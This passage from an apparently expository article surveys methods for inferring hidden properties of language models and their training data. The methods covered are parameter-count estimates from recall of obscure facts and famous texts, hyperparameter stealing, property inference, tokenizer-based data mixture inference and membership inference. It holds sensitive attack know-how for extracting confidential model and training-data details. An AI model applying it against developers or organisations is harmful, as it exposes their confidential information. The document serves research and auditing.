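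Carlini and colleagues explicitly excluded timing from their attack. NightVision recovers only the width without timing, so its estimates of depth and parameter count aren't evidence that a model's answers alone reveal those attributes.

### What width says about a model

Width is a precise structural property, but it says surprisingly little about a model's size. These four models from Ellis and colleagues' study are all 2,048 wide:

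| Model | Layers | Parameters | Parameters used for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 1.24 billion | all |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 3.09 billion | all |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 6.92 billion | 1.28 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 30.5 billion | 3.4 billion |

Finlayson and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5-turbo probably used around 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have about that many. They acknowledged that the total number of parameters could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model. Their estimate depends on a guess about the width and on the assumption that OpenAI builds models with the usual number of parameters for their width.

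Width is more useful for checking a specific claim. If a company says it is serving Llama 3.1 8B, which has a width of 4,096, but its answers to many thousands of prompts span only 2,048 dimensions, the claim is almost certainly false. If they span 4,096, the claim might be true, but the company could also be serving Qwen3 8B, which has the same width. A customer who measures the width every month would notice a switch to a narrower model, but not to another model of the same width.

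Measuring width is less useful for checking a declared parameter count. A developer could declare 1.2 billion parameters for a model that has 30.5 billion, and a correct width measurement wouldn't contradict the claim. An evaluator would need evidence that depends more directly on the number of parameters, such as how many obscure facts the model can recall.

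## Estimating a language model's parameter count from what it remembers

Someone who sees only a language model's answers can try to estimate its parameter count by testing how many obscure facts it can recall. For example, a model can't deduce from other facts that the town of Eliot in Maine dates from 1810. A model that reliably answers questions of this kind must have the answers stored in its weights, and a small model has less room for them.

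### How much a parameter holds

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. If a founding year could be any of about 500, picking out the right one takes about 9 bits, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁹ = 512 possibilities. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, draws on earlier experiments in which language models stored roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. This gives a minimum size:

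parameters ≥ bits of stored facts ÷ bits per parameter

At 2 bits each, 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, enough for about 1.5 billion founding years if they held nothing else. Experimenters have measured 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but a weight saved in 8 bits could in principle hold more.

No test can apply this inequality directly, because nobody can ask a model about everything it has stored. The answers to a thousand questions about founding years contain only 9,000 bits, which would fit in 4,500 parameters. A test therefore has to treat its questions as a sample and use models of publicly known size to work out how score relates to size. The result is a statistical estimate, without the inequality's guarantee.

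Sampling can work because some facts appear in training text thousands of times and others only once or twice. Small models retain mostly the common facts, while larger models also retain rarer ones. Ordinary exams are less suitable because developers keep getting better exam results from the same number of parameters. Li found that open models of a given size gained about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Their gain on obscure facts was about 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero.

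### Seven tiers and a straight line

In April 2026, Li published a test of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones, since a model can't write reliable questions about facts it doesn't have. Another 557 came from Wikidata, a public database. A further 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field together with a paper, system, institution or co-author. Most of the other 97 were added by hand.

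Six models of increasing size determine each question's tier. For example, a question goes into tier 4 if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third doesn't.

| Tier | First model to answer correctly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway (Oslo) |
| 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* (Edward Elgar) |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University (1938) |
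| 4 | Qwen3 235B | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park (1980) |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine (1810) |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia (2006) |
| 7 | None | Country of Tadekho Hill (Canada) |

Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a larger model got them wrong and a smaller one got them right, which usually means the question is ambiguous.

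Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marks the answers. In the first version of the paper, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Naming a researcher's field without any supporting detail scored 0.5. A model's overall score A is the average of its seven tier averages. Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 89 open models:

A = 0.147 × log₁₀ N + 0.132

N is the parameter count in billions, so log₁₀ N is 0 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 3 for one with a trillion. To estimate the size of a closed model, the formula runs in reverse:

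N = 10^((A − 0.132) ÷ 0.147)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 0.718. The exponent is then 0.586 ÷ 0.147 = 3.986, and N is about 9,700, which means 9.7 trillion parameters.

Small changes in the score greatly affect the estimate. Adding 0.05 to the score multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.05 ÷ 0.147), or about 2.2. On the 1,400-question test, a model could gain 0.05 by correctly answering 70 questions in a single tier that it would otherwise have declined.

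### The undeclared floor

Under this scoring, a model that guesses freely can average below zero in the harder tiers. According to the paper, these negative averages counted in full, but in May 2026 two outside researchers re-ran the published code and found that it replaced them with zero.

Suppose a small model has tier averages of 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, −0.4, −0.6, −0.8 and −0.8. Its overall score is −0.14 if the negative averages count and 0.23 if they are set to zero. This floor therefore raises the scores of small models that guess, which makes the fitted line flatter. On a flatter line, a high score corresponds to a much larger model.

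The researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including about a quarter of those on computer scientists, many of whom share a name with someone else in the field. Removing the floor and the flagged questions lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Most of the drop came from removing the floor, which on its own lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion.

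The researchers still found, as originally claimed, that scores rise with the logarithm of model size and that newer open models recall no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. They considered the basic idea sound, but they weren't confident in the estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters either.

After the corrections, R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, fell from 0.917 to 0.815, and the 90% interval widened from a factor of 3.0 in each direction to a factor of 5.7. One reader objected that the corrections had made the method worse. Any scoring rule is somewhat arbitrary, so it seems reasonable to prefer one that predicts known sizes well. This is a fair point about open models, but the largest one in the set has 1.6 trillion parameters, and a good fit up to that size can't show which rule gives the right answer for a model that may be several times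 larger.

The author accepted the criticisms in his reply. He had produced the paper with an AI agent in about four days and published it without outside review. He recalculated GPT-5.5's size with different penalties, with and without the floor, and with either all the open models or only the mixture-of-experts ones, and got results from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He agreed that he should have reported a range, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

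### The revised estimates

Li's revised paper, from July 2026, is more confident than that reply. It removes the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier average can be negative and a floor makes no difference. It also leaves out 89 ambiguous questions. The new line, fitted to 93 open models, is

A = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + 0.242

with an R² of 0.910. To test it, Li removed each model in turn, refitted the line and predicted the missing model's size. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% interval extends about threefold in each direction, from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2:

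| Closed model | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5.3 trillion | 1.7–17.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-5 with reasoning (OpenAI) | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 236 billion | 74–753 billion |

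These intervals take the scoring rule as settled. Li also reports what happens to GPT-5.5 under other rules:

| Score for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | R² | Interval factor | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | makes no difference | 0.910 | 3.2 | 4.7 trillion |
| −0.25 | yes | 0.936 | 2.6 | 4.1 trillion |
| −0.5 | no | 0.905 | 3.3 | 2.2 trillion |
| −1 | yes | 0.934 | 2.7 | 4.9 trillion |
| −1 | no | 0.830 | 5.4 | 1.5 trillion |

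The rule with no penalty and the rule with a penalty of 0.5 and no floor fit the open models about equally well, but one gives a parameter estimate for GPT-5.5 more than twice as large as the other. Li chose no penalty because that leaves nothing anyone could adjust to get a preferred answer. This is a sensible reason for choosing a rule in advance, but it doesn't make the estimate more likely to be right.

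The estimate has also changed for reasons other than scoring. When Li first tried scoring without a penalty, in his reply to the critics, he estimated GPT-5.5 at 7.6 trillion parameters. The revised paper uses the same rule but estimates 4.7 trillion. Li says that removing the ambiguous questions changed individual estimates by less than 5%, so most of the difference must come from other changes to the data, such as which open models he used.

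The fit leaves out open models that refused too often or that later training had damaged. Leaving them out improves the fit, but an outsider can't look up a closed model's true size to check whether it belongs with the excluded models.

### Refusals and guesses

The estimate of 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 looks surprisingly small for a recent Anthropic flagship. With reasoning switched off, the estimates for its predecessors were 892 billion for Opus 4.5, 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6 and 538 billion for Opus 4.7. Li attributes the decline to refusals, which have become much more common in the later versions. A refusal scores zero, as if the model didn't know the answer.

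Refusals can shift an estimate by far more than the stated interval. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the revised line, those scores correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters, a ratio of more than 20. In tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85%. Anthropic could have made the newer model smaller, but the refusals are a simpler explanation for most of the gap.

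Some OpenAI models guess instead of refusing. When GPT-4.1 couldn't answer a question in the hardest three tiers, it gave a wrong answer rather than a refusal at least 98% of the time. If wrong answers aren't penalised, guessing never lowers a model's score and sometimes raises it, since the model might correctly guess that an unfamiliar hill is in Canada. Without a penalty, the estimate is 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 538 billion for Claude Opus 4.7. If each wrong answer loses 2 points, with the floor in place, the estimate for GPT-4.1 falls to 1.3 trillion and the one for Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion, so the scoring rule changes which model is estimated to be larger.

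Li describes the estimates for models that refuse a lot as lower bounds. Refusals can only lower an estimate, because they hide facts the model knows, but other influences can raise it. The test that left out one model at a time estimated Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size. A closed model with the same bias could refuse a fair number of questions and still have its size overestimated.

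### Total and active parameters

For a mixture-of-experts model, a size estimate could reflect either the total parameter count or only the parameters active for each token. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 26 billion parameters in total and about 4 billion active. Its score of 45.2% corresponds to an estimate of 21 billion, much closer to the total. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, Li found that scores correlated more strongly with total parameters (R² of 0.67) than with active parameters (R² of 0.41). This makes sense if training spreads facts across all the experts.

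The difference between those two values of R² somewhat overstates the advantage of total parameters over active ones. Most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range makes any relationship harder to detect. Total parameters are still the better guide when judged by prediction error, but by a smaller margin. In the first version of the study, the typical error in predicting size was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones.

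Recall can therefore distinguish between models of the same width. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are both 2,048 wide, but the revised line predicts scores of about 26% and 48% respectively. A developer who declared the first model's size for the second would understate its parameter count 25-fold, so a recall test would probably expose the false claim unless the model refused many of the questions.

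### Beyond the largest known model

The estimates are weakest for the largest models, which people are most curious about. At the top of the range, Li has reference models at only two sizes, about 1 trillion parameters (Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6) and 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek V4 Pro). Every estimate above 1.6 trillion depends on the line staying straight beyond the data.

The scores by tier give a reason to doubt this. Among the open models, a tenfold increase in size raised the scores in tiers 1 to 7 by about 7, 14, 28, 30, 22, 8 and 2 percentage points. The average, 16 points, is the slope of the line. A very large model has little left to gain in the early tiers. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scores at least 95% in each of the first four tiers and 82% in the fifth, so its successors can improve much further only in tiers 6 and 7, where size has made little difference so far. The overall line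 will stay straight only if scores in these two tiers start to rise much faster with size just as the others level off. That may well happen, since scores in each tier seem to climb over a different range of sizes, but no open model is large enough to confirm it.

Another problem with Tier 6 is that it consists of questions Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly, so that model's high score on it (94%) was almost guaranteed. The first version of the paper estimated that Gemini 3.1 Pro had about 41 trillion parameters, but the revised version leaves the whole Gemini 3 family out of its table of estimates.

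DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest reference model, scored 17.3 percentage points higher when it reasoned before answering, which multiplies its estimated size by about 12 even though reasoning adds no parameters. Reasoning may help the model retrieve facts it has stored, but across 30 models tested both ways the average gain was only 2.3 points, and some models did worse. An outsider can't tell how much of a closed model's score comes from reasoning.

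### Famous texts instead of obscure facts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests how well models recall texts that nearly every language model has seen many times. For example, a model is given a few consecutive words from *Alice in Wonderland* and has to supply the next one. Larger models tend to get more of these words right. Scoring the answers doesn't require a second model, because each word can be checked against the original text.

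The method assumes that a sufficiently famous text is about equally common in every model's training data. It also assumes that a model's size affects its accuracy on such texts more than any other property does, including its architecture and the length of its training.

Nikolić used 37 texts, among them *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. From each text he took 100 passages at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens, and asked each model for the next word using five differently worded prompts. He counted a passage as correct if any of the five answers was right. He did the same with four obscure recent works, to measure how well each model predicts text it has probably not memorised. This took 123,000 queries per model.

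Each model then has 444 numbers, which are its accuracy for every text and length, before and after subtracting its accuracy on the obscure works. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of these numbers that varies most between models. Nikolić calls this sum z and relates it to size using 19 dense models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every token:

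estimated parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

A model with z = 2 would be estimated at about 142 billion parameters. When he left out each dense model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. He therefore halves the estimate to get a lower bound, here 71 billion.

A second method compares models in pairs. For each of the 37 texts, it calculates how much more accurate one model is than the other. If neither model had a real advantage, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Flipping the signs of the differences in many combinations shows how often chance alone would produce a total as large as the real one. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the more accurate model is classified as larger. Among the 19 dense models, about nine in ten of these classifications were correct. The second lower bound for an unknown model is the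 size of the largest dense model it beats in this test, and Nikolić reports whichever bound is higher.

Only two of the 19 models have more than 124 billion parameters, and both are versions of the same 405-billion-parameter Llama model, so holding one out still left a close relative in the data. The pairwise method also can't give a bound above 405 billion.

### What the lower bounds add

Nikolić tried the method on 16 open mixture-of-experts models and reports that no bound exceeded the true size. The bounds ranged from 11% of the true size, for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, to 86%, for WizardLM-2 8x22B.

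The second case is doubtful. Nikolić lists WizardLM-2 at 176 billion parameters, which is eight times 22 billion. But it is a version of Mixtral 8x22B, whose experts share some layers, and Mistral gives that model's total as 141 billion. The bound of 151 billion would then be slightly too high. The estimate before halving was 302 billion, which exceeds even the 176 billion figure, although he argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't appear larger than its total. Reporting the higher of two bounds also makes an overestimate more likely than using either one alone. The bounds still look useful, but they aren't guaranteed to hold.

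He then applied the method to 21 closed models. Five of them can be compared with the revised estimates from obscure facts (Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 used reasoning in Li's test but not in Nikolić's):

| Closed model | Li's estimate and 90% interval | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1 trillion) | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion (240 billion–2.5 trillion) | 405 billion |
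| GPT-5.3 | 1.1 trillion (330 billion–3.4 trillion) | 217 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (334 billion–3.4 trillion) | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (677 billion–6.9 trillion) | 111 billion |

The two sets of figures are consistent, because 111 billion parameters is a lower bound and 2.2 trillion is above it. The lower bound would rule out the bottom of Li's interval for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it doesn't narrow Li's estimates for the OpenAI models.

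GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion parameters. A bound from the pairwise method has to equal the size of one of the dense models, and 111 billion is the size of Cohere's Command A. In Nikolić's own tests, four open models with between 397 billion and 1 trillion parameters received the same bound. OpenAI's models could differ in size just as much, so it is hard to accept his suggestion, based on their shared bound, that OpenAI may have stopped increasing the size of its models.

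The methods show opposite changes in size for Anthropic's small Haiku models. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 54.3% on obscure facts and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 47.1%, which would imply a drop from about 78 to 28 billion parameters. Nikolić's bound rises from 35 to 49 billion. He attributes this to Li's penalty for wrong answers, but the drop remains in the revised scores, which have no penalty. Refusals are a better explanation. They probably matter less when a model only has to continue a sentence from a classic, though a strict copyright filter could interfere with that too.

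### When developers change the training data

A model can recall only what its training text contained. Li found that recall depends on how often the text states a particular fact, and that the subject's fame is only a rough guide to that frequency. Models are better at giving a journal's founding year than that of an equally prominent town, perhaps because bibliographies often repeat details about journals.

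A developer's choice of training data could therefore look like a difference in size. Suppose a company trains its model on unusually thorough academic and geographical records, and the model correctly answers an extra fifth of the questions in tiers 5, 6 and 7. Its overall score would rise by 0.086, and its estimated size would become about 3.5 times larger. That change would exceed the stated interval even though the model's parameter count stayed the same.

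Developers might also train newer models less on rare facts, especially if the models can search the web, and more on generated text and reasoning problems. Those models would then look smaller than they are. Li's comparison of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 shows no clear sign of this. If anything, scores at a given size rose slightly, and the data are consistent with a rise large enough to inflate estimates by a factor of about 1.8 each year. Closed models may have changed in ways that open ones haven't.

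Famous texts should be less sensitive to such choices. In support of his first assumption, Nikolić shows that which of the 37 texts are easiest to continue is largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). For the four obscure works the average was 0.43, but four works are too few for a stable ranking. The high correlation for the 37 texts is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model trained on every classic ten times as often as other models could still produce the same ranking.

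Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a larger one, might also make a small model look larger than it is by teaching it many of the larger model's facts. But the small model's capacity limits how many facts it can store, so it should look no larger than a model of the same size trained for a very long time on ordinary text. Experiments on open models with known teachers could check this. The obscure questions may help identify which models were distilled from others, since related models tend to give the same wrong answers, but they don't show how much distillation changes the size estimate.

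A developer could also distort the result on purpose. Nikolić assumes that nobody has tried to, and acknowledges that a model trained to forget public-domain books would look too small. A model that searches the web could look too large, because it can answer questions without storing the facts. Li published the 1,400 questions along with the code, despite saying elsewhere in the paper that they should stay private, so a future model could score well by training on them. The same procedure can generate a new set in a few hours, but anyone who uses one will have to retest the open models and fit a new line.

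## Inferring training data and training settings

A developer's choice of training data can distort an estimate of a model's size, but outsiders often want to know about the data for its own sake. They may also want to know the training settings. In simple models, they can sometimes calculate a setting exactly.

### Solving for a penalty

Many training methods minimise the error on the training data plus a penalty that keeps the weights small. The developer or an automatic search sets the strength of this penalty before the final training run. Wang and Gong (2018) showed in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* how to work out that strength after training. Training ideally ends at the weights that minimise the total of error and penalty. At that point the gradient (the slope of the total with respect to each weight) is zero, which gives an equation linking the penalty's strength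 to the data and the learned weights.

Take a model with one weight, f(x) = wx, and two training examples. The target is 1 for an input of 1, and 2 for an input of 2. Ridge regression, which penalises the square of the weight, minimises

(1 − w)² + (2 − 2w)² + λw²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The first two terms add up to 5(1 − w)², so setting the slope to zero gives

−10(1 − w) + 2λw = 0

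w = 5 ÷ (5 + λ)

Without a penalty, w would be 1. An outsider who queries the model at x = 1 and gets 0.5 can conclude that w is 0.5 and λ is 5.

This works only if the outsider knows the training data and the exact form of the objective. If the targets had been 0.5 and 1, a model with no penalty would also have answered 0.5. If the developer had minimised the average squared error instead of the sum, the same answer would imply a penalty of 2.5.

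More weights give more equations, and Wang and Gong choose the λ that fits them best. Their estimates for regression models were off by less than one part in 10,000. The error grows if training stops short of the minimum or if the provider rounds the weights. For some methods, though, rounding to one decimal place still left the estimate within about 0.1% of the true value.

Wang and Gong also tried the attack on Amazon's machine-learning service, which hid both the weights and the penalty. Searching for a good penalty is the expensive part of training there. They trained a model on 3% of their data, recovered its weights with 200 queries, solved for the penalty and retrained on all the data with it. This cost $0.16 instead of $1.02, and the accuracy was within 1% of the more expensive model's. They measured the retrained model's accuracy, not the error in the estimated penalty, so the result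 shows that the estimate was good enough to use but not how close it was to the true value.

The attack suited Amazon's customers because they had supplied the training data themselves. Someone studying a commercial language model doesn't have the data, and developers usually stop training such models well before they reach a minimum of the objective. Settings such as batch size don't appear in the objective, so there is no equation to solve for them. Oh and colleagues' metamodel had to predict them from patterns in the answers.

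### Facts about a whole training set

Property inference looks for a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of speakers with a particular accent. The usual method is to train a metamodel on reference models, some with the property in their training data and some without. Ateniese, Felici and colleagues introduced this approach in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013; journal version 2015).

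They tested it on speech recognisers trained either only on recordings of Indian English speakers or only on recordings of other speakers. Their decision tree used the numbers stored in a recogniser for each speech sound to predict which group the recogniser belonged to. It was right for 91% of the sounds, and for 97% when they kept only the five most informative ones. In another experiment, it predicted whether classifiers of internet traffic had been trained on traffic to Google's search engine, and was right about 96% of the time. These classifiers were support vector machines, which keep some of their training examples in the finished model, so the decision tree had direct access to some of the training data.

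Both experiments required the complete classifier and knowledge of its training algorithm. The training sets were also deliberately lopsided, and a moderate imbalance would be harder to detect.

Ganju and colleagues extended the method to fully connected neural networks in 2018, again with access to the weights. Two equivalent networks can give a metamodel quite different inputs if their units are in a different order. According to *Lessons Learned* (2022), Ganju's team solved this problem by treating each layer's units as an unordered set. The survey *Inference Attacks* (2024) reports that this raised the lowest accuracy by 30 percentage points and the highest by 27.

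Access to the weights is not essential. In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) developed an attack that uses only a classifier's answers and outperforms the best weight-based attack in most settings. But they point out that many supposedly black-box attacks assume full knowledge of how the developer trained the model. The attack in *Property Inference From Poisoning* (2021) needs only the predicted labels, but the attacker must first add examples to the training data.

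### Counting the patients a chatbot invents

A language model can produce text that resembles its training data, so an outsider can sometimes estimate a property of that data by counting how often it appears in the model's output. *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2021) did this with image generators. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), Huang, Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned language models on patient-doctor conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. They then gave each model openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collected thousands of continuations and had GPT-4o label the gender of each imaginary patient.

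They compared this with two other methods. One was to ask the model for the percentage. The other was a metamodel that estimated the percentage from how often certain words appeared, such as "his" or "ovaries". The table gives the average error for Llama 3 in percentage points:

| Method | Fine-tuned on whole conversations | Fine-tuned on the doctor's replies only |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 12.7 | 13.0 |
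| Counting patients in generated text | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Metamodel using word frequencies | 3.9 | 8.8 |

Counting worked very well when fine-tuning had covered the patients' words. It worked less well when fine-tuning covered only the replies, which does not directly train the model to write as a patient. Before any fine-tuning, about 63% of the patients the model invented were female, and the estimates were worst when the true share was 30%. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot only on its staff's replies may therefore reveal less about its customers, at least through this method.

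Asking the model for the share was not a reliable alternative. Its answers were close when the true share was 50% but far off when it was 30% or 70%, as they would be if it always answered about 50%.

The word-frequency method did better on the harder task because it had far more information. The researchers trained at least 35 reference models on similar conversations, using the target's base model, fine-tuning procedure and dataset size. When they used Llama 3 for the reference models but the target was a Llama 1 model, the error in the replies-only setting rose from about 7 points to about 20 for the two most unbalanced datasets.

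*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses little risk to individuals, because it reveals facts about a dataset rather than about any one person in it. An exception is a model trained on a single person's phone. Huang and colleagues focus instead on organisations. A hospital, for example, might not want outsiders to learn how many of its patients have HIV, even if nobody could identify the patients.

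### What a tokenizer's merge list contains

Before a language model can process text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with individual bytes (mostly single characters in English), finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It then recounts the pairs and repeats this tens of thousands of times, producing an ordered list of merges.

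Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, realised that the order constrains the mix of text in the sample. Suppose the sample contained only English and computer code, and let α be the share of English. These are invented counts for three pairs, per thousand characters:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 20 | 5 |
| semicolon + new line | 0 | 12 |
| i + n | 16 | 4 |

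If "th" was the first merge, it must have been at least as common as a semicolon followed by a new line:

20α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 12(1 − α), so α ≥ 26%

If the semicolon and new line came next, ahead of "in", then

12(1 − α) ≥ 16α + 4(1 − α), so α ≤ 33%

Two merges have already narrowed the share of English to between 26% and 33%. In general, if cᵢ(p) is the frequency of pair p in category i after all the earlier merges, and m is the pair merged next, then

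Σ αᵢcᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢcᵢ(p) for every other pair p

Hayase and colleagues estimated the frequencies from their own samples of each category. The samples never match the developer's text exactly, so some of the constraints conflict. They therefore used linear programming to find the shares that kept the total violation of the constraints as small as possible.

The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 12 for random guessing. With five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, it was about 1.3 points, compared with 20. Languages are easier to separate because they share fewer common pairs. The method was less accurate when the frequencies came from a different source than the training text. When the ten-language tokenizers were trained on web pages but the frequencies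 came from Wikipedia, the error rose to about 1.7 points.

They then applied it to the tokenizers of well-known models:

| Tokenizer | English | Other languages | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.2% | 3.2% | 62.6% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 38.8% | 3.7% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 82.1% | 2.7% | 15.2% |
| Gemma | 45.7% | 28.4% | 25.9% |
| Merges that Llama 3 added to GPT-3.5's | 21.3% | 48.5% | 30.2% |

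GPT-4o's tokenizer came out at 39.0% non-English, which fits OpenAI's description of the model as more multilingual than its predecessors.

These figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the first Llama model's training data, but the estimate for its tokenizer is 23.1%. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture. The estimate for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages, is also surprisingly high, at 15.4% books. Some of those pages contained books, but the method may also be misclassifying other carefully edited prose as books.

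The tokenizer's merge list is a by-product of preparing the training data rather than part of the model's behaviour. Companies publish it so that customers can work out in advance how many tokens they will pay for, and outsiders can then analyse it without querying the model. But a company can keep the list private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3's. The list may also describe another company's data, because developers reuse one another's tokenizers, as Meta did when it copied 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer for Llama 3.

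### Estimating the mixture from text alone

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, try to recover the training mixture from a model's output. They use neutral prompts to generate a large sample of text, and a classifier sorts it into categories such as web pages, code and books. The classifier makes mistakes, but the researchers can measure how often it confuses each pair of categories and correct for this. Suppose it recognises 90% of code and mislabels 20% of web text as code. If it labels 34% of a model's output as code, the true share π satisfies

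0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.34

so π is 20%. With K categories there are K such equations, and the method finds the shares that fit them best while adding up to 100%.

Luo and colleagues score each estimate by its overlap with the published mixture:

overlap = 1 − ½ Σ |true share − estimated share|

With six categories, the overlap was about 95% for two Llama models and 94% for OLMo-1B. It fell to 62–66% with 17 categories, and to 30% with 87 programming languages, many of which look alike.

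Web pages dominate these mixtures, so the six-category scores are less impressive than they seem. Web pages make up 81.1% of OLMo-1B's training data, so a guess of "100% web" would have an overlap of 81.1%. For OLMo-2 the same guess would score 95.5%, higher than the method's 89.2%. The method beat the guess on OLMo-3, with 86.4% against 76.9%, but it estimated the share of books at 3.4% when the true figure was 12.6%.

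The prompt also affects the result: the overlap for OLMo-1B dropped from 94% to 23% when coding prompts replaced neutral ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to follow instructions, as nearly every commercial chatbot has been, can also shift its output away from the original mixture. Their method looks more promising for comparing similar models. When they replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of a small model's training text with toxic passages, it estimated the toxic share at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, which would be accurate enough to decide which model to examine first.

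### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference means determining whether a model was trained on a particular example. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) showed that this was possible for classifiers built with Amazon's and Google's services, even when the attacker didn't know the algorithm or architecture. Classifiers tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, especially if they have overfitted, or learned details specific to those examples.

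For a language model, the simplest test uses the average loss over a text's n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

A low loss on a text means the model predicts the text well. The model may have been trained on it, but the text may instead be full of clichés, so the investigator has to compare the loss with the loss on similar text that the model wasn't trained on. The test also requires the probabilities the model assigns to words the investigator supplies, and commercial services rarely provide those probabilities.

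Many papers reported success with language models, but their test sets were often flawed. Researchers commonly used older documents as members and documents published after the model's release as non-members. Suppose 70 out of 100 non-member articles mention events from 2024 and none of the 100 member articles do. Anyone could sort 85% of the articles correctly by looking for those events, without querying the model.

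*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) examined six datasets that researchers had assembled after the models were trained. In all six, a simple classifier based only on which words appeared detected strong differences between members and non-members. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) also found that methods with no access to the model reliably separated the two groups, and concluded that existing evaluations could not be trusted.

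With fairer comparisons, many attacks do little better than chance. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. Developers train models on enormous datasets and often use each document only once, so a single document has little effect on the model. Documents also overlap so much that the distinction between members and non-members is blurred, since an article outside the training data may consist largely of phrases that appear in it.

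To show that a low loss is evidence of training, copyright owners also need to know how often the model would give the same article such a low loss if it hadn't trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that they can't know this without a proper sample of text the model hasn't trained on. An owner could create such a sample in advance by writing 1,000 random sentences and publishing one chosen at random. If a later model gives the published sentence the lowest loss of the 1,000, the probability of this happening by chance is 0.1%.

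Researchers have since built better tests. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses models whose developers saved copies partway through training and published the order of the data. Text used in training just before a copy was saved counts as seen by that copy, and text used just after counts as unseen. Both come from the same source, so they can't be told apart by date or topic. The test works only for open models.

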